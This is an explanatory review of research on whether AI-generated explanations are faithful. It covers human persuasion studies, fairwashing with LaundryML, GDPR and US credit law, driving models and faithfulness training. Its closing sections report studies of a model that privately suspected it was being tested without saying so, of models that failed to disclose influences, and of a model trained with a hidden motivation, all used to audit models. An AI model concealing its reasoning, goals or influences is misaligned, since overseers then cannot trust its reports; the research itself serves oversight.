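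Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion, which is that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8, so it did help somewhat. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and people who read it made as many correct judgements overall, 60.4%, as people who read both sides. With only 25 people in each condition, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are still the most promising of the five, because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them.

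Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model, DeepSeek-R1, reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning texts and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments without any information about how DeepSeek-R1 had solved the problem. It had received only the problem and the answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

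Participants also didn't judge answers more accurately when they felt that they understood. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

People in both of these experiments started out unsure of the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked instead about common sense, which most people can judge well. They took 100 questions from two standard datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might go to listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. The researchers collected 3,000 human ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 ("impossible")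 to 5 ("very likely"), and compared them with earlier ratings that people had given without any argument.

| Arguments shown | Social IQA, correct answer | Social IQA, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, correct answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

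Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more likely to readers, but made correct answers seem less likely. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between their ratings shrank from 1.94 points to 1.05. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers expect a speaker to say no more than necessary, so someone who argues that an obvious answer is "plausible" seems to admit that it is only plausible. When 17 language models rated the same answers, supporting arguments raised their average ratings of both correct and wrong answers.

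Arguments on both sides had looked like the best option for the exam problems, but here they also narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers. The difference probably comes from what readers already knew. A reason to doubt the answer helps someone who can't solve a physics problem, but not someone who already knows that a bedroom is private. Presenting both sides is not a safe default for every kind of question.

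### Studies in which explanations helped or made little difference

Some experiments have found clear benefits. *LLM4Trust*, a 2026 paper on using language models to assess how far one party should trust another, included a test with 20 volunteers. It reports that they were 28.97% more accurate and 24.73% more confident on 12 questions when they had a language model's explanations. The study was small, and accuracy can rise this way just because people follow a model that is usually right. This is useful while the model is reliable, but the added confidence would be harmful on questions where the model is unreliable.

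Explanations don't always improve people's opinion of a machine. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses, and asked them to bet on which would win. Both robots chose their moves with the same trained network. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. In the third, neither explained its moves.

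The explanations, such as "I have blocked my opponent here", came from 12 handwritten rules that justified each move after the network had chosen it. The generator hadn't learned from human explanations, but like the one for *Frogger*, it described what would make a move sensible rather than how the network had picked it.

Participants found the explaining robot more lively and more human-like than the other, with average human-likeness scores of 12.42 and 10.97. They did not rate it as more competent, intelligent or safe, though with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect on perceived competence. The players in the clips were also opponents in a game, and nobody had to decide whether to follow their advice.

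## Which purposes such an explanation can serve

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether n² + n is even for every whole number n. The chatbot answers yes and gives a proof: n² + n equals n(n + 1), one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and an even number times a whole number is even. The student can check every step. If the steps are correct, the answer is right, even if the model reached it by testing a few values and guessing.

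Now suppose a bank's software refuses the student a loan, with the explanation that her income is too low for the amount she wants. She can check that her income is low, but not whether the software used it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A rationale unconnected to the software's computation may explain well why she isn't creditworthy, but it is only a guess at why the software refused her.

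Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recommended that researchers who offer after-the-fact explanations set a clear objective and show that the explanations achieve it. By that standard, a rationale can succeed for one purpose and fail for another.

### Checking an answer

The proof is useful because its steps, if true, guarantee the conclusion, so nothing the model left out could overturn it. Most reasons are weaker. In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, everything in an explanation could be true while the diagnosis was wrong. A reader who checks such a reason also has to consider what else could explain the evidence, and a label-conditioned generator won't help with that.

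Such reasons can still help people who know the subject. Lipton compares them to advice from a doctoral supervisor. A student who asks where to submit a paper can combine the supervisor's reasons with what she already knows, which she couldn't do if the supervisor just named a conference. A diagnosis system could likewise inform a doctor by showing similar past cases, without revealing how the system works.

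A rationale could even be legitimate in lending. Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision after receiving the software's recommendation with a rationale about low income. If she checks the income against the bank's rules and refuses the loan because of it, low income is the reason for her decision, even if the software relied on other factors. This is true only if she would have approved the loan had the income been high enough. If she follows every recommendation, the factors the software used still determine the outcome.

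### Reassuring a user

Rationales can reassure people. The student who has checked the proof has good grounds to feel reassured. The refused applicant may feel reassured too, because low income sounds like a fair reason, and so may never complain about a decision that was based on something else.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) called it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description of a complex system to increase trust if users can't understand the description's limitations. They thought it even worse to optimize the description to hide the system's undesirable features. The objection seems even stronger against a rationale, which isn't a simplified description because it doesn't start from how the system works.

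The best reply is that users can sometimes understand the limitations. A rationale doesn't mislead a reader who knows that it is an argument for the answer and not an account of how the system found it. Gilpin and colleagues propose that systems offer more complete descriptions, even if these are harder to follow, but that won't work here because a generator with no access to the decision system has no fuller account to offer.

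Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, object that researchers concentrate on getting users to trust systems instead of making the systems trustworthy. A system can then win trust it doesn't deserve, which they regard as a new kind of dark pattern. The grounds for trusting a self-driving car, for example, are its safety record, which the manufacturer can publish. Lipton makes a similar point: if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can earn it without any explanation. Someone who is afraid of a safe car still loses something by refusing to ride in it, and a rationale may comfort them more than a statistic would. This is harmless if the car's record is good, but a rationale can't make up for a bad or missing record.

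### Predicting and repairing the system

To predict what a system will do, a reader needs a pattern that holds across many cases, but the pattern doesn't have to match the system's computation. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that many so-called explanations are summaries of how a model's predictions vary with its inputs. Such a summary can correctly predict the model's output in most new cases. A rationale generator only imitates what a person would say about one case, so its rationales will help with prediction mainly when the system behaves much as a person would.

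The refused applicant wants to predict what would get her next application accepted. If the rationale gives her income as the reason, but the software actually refused her because of her debts, she might wait a year for a pay rise that won't help. The student with the proof doesn't need to predict anything about the chatbot, since the proof covers every whole number.

To repair a system, a developer needs to know what caused the fault. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient. A generator trained on radiologists' reports would probably write about the patient's lungs instead, because radiologists don't cite the type of machine as evidence of disease. A developer who relied on its rationales would miss the fault. Similarly, the *Frogger* participants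 who hoped to fix a robot's reasoning would have been fixing the wrong thing.

Rudin adds that an explanation can make repair harder, because it gives developers two models to troubleshoot. If the rationale for an X-ray's classification seems wrong, the fault could be in the classifier, the generator or both. Yet troubleshooting is a common use of explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that explanations were often used only for internal troubleshooting and never reached users.

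If the student's proof contains a mistake, she can correct that step, and the proof will then be as good as any other. But correcting the proof doesn't change the chatbot, which may make the same mistake again.

### Contesting a decision

Lipton suggests that an explanation must meet two conditions for people to use it to contest a decision. Its claims must be falsifiable, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are false. A rationale can meet the first condition and still be useless. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because the bank's records wrongly list four missed payments, but the rationale gives low income as the reason. The applicant sends payslips showing that she earns more than the bank thought, and the bank corrects her income. The software refuses her again because the missed payments are still in the bank's records. If the rationale had mentioned the missed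 payments, she could have spotted the error at once.

Errors like this may be common. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its calculation uses more than 130 factors. If each entry has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

A defendant can't tell which errors matter without knowing which factors counted.

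Even a true explanation can be inadequate. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, but only the second would give her grounds to complain of discrimination. An explanation useful for contesting a decision therefore has to be faithful and include any factor that could make the decision mistaken or unlawful.

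### Fairwashing

A company could also search for an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how to automate this search. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and they call the process of finding a suitable explanation "rationalization". Their program, LaundryML, needs only the unfair model's decisions. It produces short lists of if-then rules that imitate those decisions but treat two groups more equally than the model does.

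The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between how often a favourable prediction, such as a high income, goes to each group:

U = | P(favourable, group A) − P(favourable, group B) |

LaundryML then looks for rule lists that minimize

(1 − β) · D + β · U + λ · K

where D is the share of cases in which the rules disagree with the model and K is the number of rules. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and λ keeps the list short.

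Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on two models. One used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other used Florida criminal records to predict reoffending. The researchers considered only rule lists that at least halved the gap between men and women or between racial groups, and chose the one that agreed with the model most often. They also used an auditing tool to rank the factors by their influence on the predictions.

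| | Census records | Criminal records |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's predictions | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap in the explanation's predictions | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Explanation agrees with the model | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Rank of gender or race in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of gender or race in the explanation | Last | 13th |

The explanation for the criminal records isn't very good, because its predictions differ from the model's in about a quarter of the cases. An auditor who could compare the two sets of predictions would notice. Individual complaints are easier to fairwash, because the explanation has to match the model's decision for only one person and look fair among the people most similar to her. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women in the census data who had received the unfavourable prediction. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that matched the model's decision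 and had a gap of zero.

Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) noticed that their explanations fitted new people slightly less well than the group used to create them, which might have offered a way to detect the deception. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that fairwashed explanations could carry over to new cases and even to other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

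These experiments used rule lists, but a rationale generator could probably serve the same purpose with less effort. An auditor can test a rule list because it makes a prediction about every applicant, whereas a rationale such as "Your income was too low" makes no definite prediction about anyone else unless the bank states what income would have been enough.

Lipton warned that optimizing explanations to satisfy people could produce "misleading but plausible explanations", deliberately or not. Lipton compared this to hiring and university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

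### Objections to explaining decisions afterwards

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants to replace opaque models instead of explaining them. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't know whether to trust it in their own case.

The kind of correlation that let Lakkaraju and Bastani hide a classifier's use of race could also produce an explanation that makes a model look as if it used race when it used only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race.

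Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. One example predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of three cases:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

This model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require organizations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

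An explanation of a single decision, such as "The software refused you because your debts are more than half your income", can be entirely true even though it leaves out most of the model. The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too strong for single decisions. Simple models also aren't always available to replace complex ones. In 2022, Gilpin and colleagues agreed that interpretable models are preferable when other things are equal, but thought them infeasible in complex systems such as self-driving cars. Lipton worried that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could hinder better health care.

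These replies are a good defense of explanations that researchers derive from the decision system, though even those explanations have a poor record. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) found few methods whose after-the-fact explanations were consistently faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such methods can succeed in principle but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimizes a model only for prediction.

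The replies defend a rationale generator much less well, because its sentence about debts would be true only if it happened to match what the software did. They are also weak for loans, because, according to Rudin, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on data made up of meaningful facts such as income and debt. The objection does not apply to the proof, because Rudin is concerned with explanations of how a model works, and the proof explains why something is true.

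Wang objects to giving plausible rationales credit for explaining decisions, and proposes a test that they would have to pass first. The test is for accounts of human choices, so applying it to decisions by software is an inference. For the loan, it would have four steps:

1. State what the explanation is supposed to get right, such as whether income affected the refusal.
2. Choose a weaker rival, such as a generator that receives only the application and the refusal.
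3. Change the income on many applications, run the software again, and check whether the explanation predicts the new decisions better than the rival does.
4. Claim success only for the kinds of application tested.

This should be easier for software than for people, because a bank can run the same application twice with one fact changed.

Wang considers the opposing, pragmatic view that if a rationale helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision, it counts as an explanation for that purpose. Wang accepts this for text meant for users, as long as nobody mistakes it for scientific evidence about why the decision happened. But the rationale about low income fails even the pragmatic test, because it led the applicant to contest the wrong fact.

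### Calling it a justification

One response to these objections is to keep the rationales but rename them. Hendricks and colleagues called their bird sentences justifications, and Rudin wants people to call approximations of a model "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The label "justification" is adequate for a proof, since a justification is all the student needs.

An honest label on the explanation for a loan refusal would have to read something like "This is a reason that would support the decision. The software may not have used it." An applicant who understood this would ask what the software did use. The label would prevent a misunderstanding, but it would also make clear that the explanation isn't what she needs.

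The word "justification" alone might not achieve even that. In everyday English, the bank's justification for refusing a loan is the reason the bank gives for its decision, so many readers would probably take the label to mean what it is supposed to rule out.

Neither Hendricks and colleagues nor Rudin tested whether readers heed such labels. The closest evidence comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani's small bail study, in which misleading explanations won people's trust despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. That warning, however, concerned a different misunderstanding. A direct test would give two groups the same rationales, add the label for one group, and ask everyone which facts the software had used. If both groups were equally likely to name the facts in the rationale, the label would have failed, even if people remembered reading it.

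### What the law asks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Rudin wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether such information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's highest court has since largely answered this question.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert for the court in Vienna thought she should receive the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different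 data receive the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that the organization responsible for the data must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. An organization that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she can see.

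The Court did not discuss generated text, but the words "actually applied" imply that a rationale unconnected to the computation would not be enough, because it might name data that the system never used. The Court also requires the information to be intelligible, so a generator could still be used to make a verified account easier to read.

A scoring company may still have this duty even if it leaves the final decision to someone else. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

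Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

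Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for classifying these high-risk systems and the main requirements for them until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so the right is formally in force. Together, these provisions suggest that few people will be able to use this right against a bank before December 2027, but this is an inference, not a ruling.

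Article 86's implications for a rationale are also a matter of inference. A bank can describe the software's role from its own procedures, for example by explaining that staff refuse every application below a certain score, and a rationale generator adds nothing to that description. The phrase about the decision's main elements is less strict than "actually applied", so a company might argue that any good supporting reason is enough. A court seems more likely to ask for the elements that counted in the decision, because the person couldn't challenge the decision effectively without them.

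US law is more explicit about credit. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may give only factors from that system and may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

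The commentary hardly allows a rationale unconnected to the computation. If the system scored the age of the car and the generator gave low income as the reason, the notice would break the rule even if it sounded sensible. A generator trained on human explanations would be especially likely to make this mistake, because few people would give the age of a car as a reason to refuse a loan. A lender could presumably still use a language model to word the notice, but the lender would have to take the factors from the scoring system and check that the model hadn't changed them.

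## Ways of tying the explanation to the computation

A lender can find the factors behind a refusal because its scoring system lists them, but a neural network that drives a car from camera images has no such list. In 2018, Kim and colleagues tried to get closer to one by training a controller to drive, then training explanation generators with different links to the controller and comparing the results.

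### Linking a car's explanation to its controller

The controller received the last four camera frames and measurements of the car's motion, and predicted its acceleration and change of course. Its first layers divided the image into 240 regions and described each region i with a list of numbers, xᵢ. The controller then gave every region a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and based its driving on the weighted average

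y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

These weights are the controller's attention map. Kim and colleagues built three generators:

- With shared attention, the generator received the controller's own weighted averages.
- With penalized attention, the generator had its own weights, and training penalized it when they differed from the controller's.
- With no link (the rationalization version), the generator had its own weights and no penalty.

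All three also received the controller's outputs. If cᵢ is the controller's weight for a region and gᵢ is the generator's, the penalty is

L_a = λ · Σ cᵢ (log cᵢ − log gᵢ)

added up over all regions and frames. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of weights match. Suppose there are only two regions, a traffic light and the rest of the street, and the controller gives the light a weight of 0.8. If the generator gives it 0.5, the sum is about 0.19. If the generator gives it only 0.2, the sum rises to 0.83. Kim and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 10. They had already frozen the controller, so the penalty could only move the generator's attention towards the controller's.

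The training text came from annotators who explained about 26,000 actions by human drivers in 77 hours of dashcam video, so it had no such connection to the controller. The annotators could skip forwards and backwards through each clip and see what happened next before explaining an action. All three generators therefore learned their sentences from observers' guesses about human drivers. The link to the controller affected only which parts of the scene the generator used.

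### What the driving scores measured

Kim and colleagues scored the explanations with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written text. They also varied the controller by adding a second penalty that made it concentrate on fewer regions.

| Generator | No concentration penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 61.99 | – | – |
| Shared attention | 62.24 | 63.36 | 66.09 |
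| Penalized attention | 64.19 | 68.56 | 69.52 |

The best linked generator scored 7.5 points higher than the unlinked one, but it also worked with a more concentrated controller. The researchers ran the unlinked generator only with the original controller, where linking added 0.25 points with shared attention and 2.2 with penalized attention. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the change to the controller, which also raised the average error in predicted acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

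Human judges found even less difference. Three judges rated the explanations for 250 clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them thought so. The explanations were correct by this measure for 64.0% of clips with no link, 62.4% with shared attention and 66.0% with penalized attention. Each rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the ratings don't show that any version was better.

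Neither score measures faithfulness. Suppose the controller slows down just before a junction because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. A faithful explanation would mention the shadow, but an observer would probably have written about the junction. The faithful explanation would therefore get a low CIDEr score, and the judges would probably mark it wrong. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the higher CIDEr scores as a gain in plausibility.

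In a more informative example, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead, and the linked generators explained that the car in front was moving slowly. The unlinked generator didn't attend to the vehicle and wrote "because it's turning to the right". The link evidently passed on some information about the controller in this clip, though a single example can't show how often that happens.

Attention also gives only a location, so attention to a junction could be a response to a light, a pedestrian or a parked van. Kim and colleagues suggest that shared attention did worst with the judges for a related reason. The controller may attend to a place where there *could* be a stop sign, which may confuse a generator that has to describe what is there.

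Kim and colleagues also caution that an attended region may have had no effect on the driving. Earlier work had tested which attended regions changed the controller's output, and discarding the others removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels. Kim and colleagues left this filtering for future work. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to paint out the vehicle ahead and check whether the car's speed and its explanation both change.

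### Reasoning that agrees with the car's path

Some newer driving models write their explanation before they plan a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, and then plans the next six seconds of driving. The model first learned from texts that people and automated tools had produced together. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that another AI model rated highly and consistency between the reasoning and the action. Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning score by 45% and consistency by 37%.

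The developers also wanted to avoid a flaw in earlier driving datasets, where annotators could watch a whole clip and so sometimes explained an action by a later event. The *Frogger* players could have made the same mistake, because they explained each move after seeing its result.

Rewarding agreement between the text and the path makes it rarer for passengers to get false information, such as "stopping for the pedestrian" while the car speeds up. But agreement doesn't show that the text influenced the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the part of the model that plans the path can use everything the language part has processed, including the images. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the image could lead the model to write "slow down for the pedestrian" and could separately lead it to plan a slower path. The text and the path would then agree because both came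 from the image, and deleting the text would not change the path.

The stated cause is harder to check than the stated action. "Slow down for the pedestrian" would pass a test that only compares the stated action with the path, even if the model braked for a puddle.

The model was also up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than a version that planned a path without reasoning, and it left the road 35% less often in simulation. These gains don't prove that the path depends on the text either, because learning to write about causes may have improved how the model processes the images.

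A researcher could test whether the text influences the driving by keeping the images, which show a pedestrian, and replacing the text with "keep going, the road is clear". If the car still brakes, it didn't need the original sentence. If it keeps going, the text does influence the path, but a wrong sentence can then make the car drive at a pedestrian. Designers therefore have a good safety reason to let the planner use the images directly, even though this makes it less certain that the explanation helps cause the driving. The explain-then-predict systems for e-SNLI could cut off the original input because their wrong labels didn't hurt anyone.

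### Training on the words that changed an answer

To train a model to give faithful explanations, researchers need some evidence of what produced its answers. With a text classifier, they can get it by changing the text. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its label fell:

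influence of w = p(label | whole text) − p(label | text without w)

A model might label the sentence "I hate waking up early" negative with a confidence of 0.95. If removing "hate" lowers the confidence to 0.40 and removing "early" lowers it to 0.93, the two words' influences are 0.55 and 0.02. The model then learns to give "hate" as its explanation. This target comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from what a person would say, so a model that had relied on "early" would learn to give that word instead.

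Doi and colleagues applied this method to two sizes of Tulu 2, a version of Meta's Llama 2, with 50,000 targets for each combination of task and style. The model had to name the most important word, blank it out, or replace it so that the label would change. To test each explanation, the researchers made the edit it implied, gave the text back to the model, and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed. The table shows the larger model's results for classifying the sentiment of short messages.

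| Style of explanation | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace it | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the model on correct labels instead of explanations produced no such improvement. However, a few combinations got worse. On SNLI, for example, the larger model's score for replacing a word fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

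The scores are low partly because the test is strict. Removing the most influential word often isn't enough to change the label, and even the researchers' own targets passed only about 30% of the time in the first two styles. The method for finding influential words has a similar weakness. If a message contains both "hate" and "awful", the label may stay negative when only one of them is removed, so each seems to have little influence even though the model relied on both.

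Naming the influential word carried over best to other tasks. A model trained this way on sentiment improved by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 on news topics, while models trained in the other two styles struggled with new tasks. Training in one style often helped with another, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a format. But most of the word-naming explanations were a single word, and a list of influential words shows little about how a model combined them. Doi and colleagues also didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's behavior.

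### Rewarding a model for naming an influence

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, moved from single words to explanations in sentences. Their method also changes the input and checks the result. One example asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the answer changes to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is therefore

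r = 1 if the word changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true; otherwise r = 0.

This reward uses the answer the model would have given without the word, which a human rater doesn't have. The researchers get that answer by running the model twice.

Cheah and colleagues made sure that half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the inserted word would earn an average reward of 0.5. Their final score was the correlation between influence and mention, which is zero for both strategies. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, both of which started with scores close to zero.

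| Inserted text | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| A hint, such as a teacher's opinion of the answer | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If mistakes were equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the explanation was right about the inserted text in about 83% of cases.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, where the highest score was 0.691, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, while Qwen3 showed no transfer. Neither model showed transfer from hints to random words. This is a serious limitation because researchers can only insert influences they have thought of, and the ones a user most needs to hear about may not be among them.

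The researchers also found that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. They trained the same models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these responses and the truth rose above 0.5. But when these models had to explain their decisions, they often wrote generic explanations and said the word had not affected them.

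Some of the improvement from the reward may not be genuine. Cheah and colleagues determined which words had changed the answer only once, using the original model, and they warn that training may have shifted the model's answers to fit that old record. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning the wrong thing but gives a reader less context. The reward depends only on whether the influential word appears, so an explanation that mentions "secretly" but misstates its effect on the answer gets the same reward as an accurate one.

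### Information that never reaches the text

Another approach is to train the network's internal state while it processes a rationale. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) use a verifier, which is a program that can compute the right answer to some question. The model produces a rationale and then a short claim. A small classifier receives the average of the network's hidden states over the words of the rationale and has to predict the verifier's output. Training minimizes

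L = L_words + λ₁ · L_claim + λ₂ · L_verifier

L_words is the usual loss for predicting text, L_claim is the error in the short claim, and L_verifier is the classifier's error.

In one experiment, the verifier was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go and estimates each side's chance of winning. The researchers divided these chances into ten ranges and trained a small classifier network on Go positions with commentary. The classifier picked the right range for 81.1% of new positions when trained with the added loss, and 25.1% without it.

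Someone reading the commentary still might not be able to tell who was winning. The network processes the board before the commentary, so its hidden states at each word can contain information about the board that the word doesn't express. But the words did contribute. When the researchers swapped the commentary for one about another position, the classifier's prediction matched the new commentary in 52% to 55% of cases and the original position in 14.5%.

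The difference between hidden states and words was much larger with computer code. The model had to state facts about short programs, such as how their running time grows with the length n of the input, and explain the programs in prose. The researchers recovered 12 kinds of facts from the hidden states with an average score of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the added loss. But the prose described unrelated algorithms. For a program that sorts a list, the model's structured claim correctly gave a running time proportional to n², but its explanation described a program that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", in time proportional to n. In a follow-up run, explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

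Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so we would expect its prose to be unrelated to the code. It is more informative that the added loss didn't correct this. The quality of the prose stayed the same when they raised the loss's weight from 1 to 10,000. The loss scores the hidden states and doesn't depend on which words the model writes.

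Information in the rationale's hidden states can affect the model's claim even if the rationale's words are wrong. In a simpler artificial task, the researchers replaced these hidden states with those from another example. The model's claim changed to match that example in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without the added loss.

Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend rewarding the model when its text agrees with the verifier. This should make explanations more accurate about the code. It wouldn't make them faithful, because the verifier reports how fast a program runs, not how the model worked that out.

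### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders work in the opposite direction, from a model's activation to a description and back. Anthropic's researchers build them from copies of the model itself. One copy, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, recovers the activation from it. If h is the original activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives the goal as making

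cos( R(V(h)), h )

as large as possible. The cosine is 1 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original.

This method doesn't require anyone to supply the correct description, which nobody knows. Unlike the *Frogger* generator's score, this score depends on the model's internal state. If a verbalizer gave two very different activations the same description, the reconstructor would get at least one of them wrong.

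In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even understandable. They still found that, for three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example by revealing a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

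Anthropic has used the method to look for things that a model doesn't write down. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude could take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the method's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for problems from a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations.

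The large difference between tests and real conversations suggests that the descriptions weren't invented at random. But the verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so if an activation contains enough information about an artificial-looking scenario, the verbalizer might add the suspicion of being tested on its own. Li and colleagues had shown that earlier verbalizers often answered from their own knowledge instead of the other model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

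Tests with a known answer are more convincing. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator then tried to find the motivation without access to the training data. It usually failed, but it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

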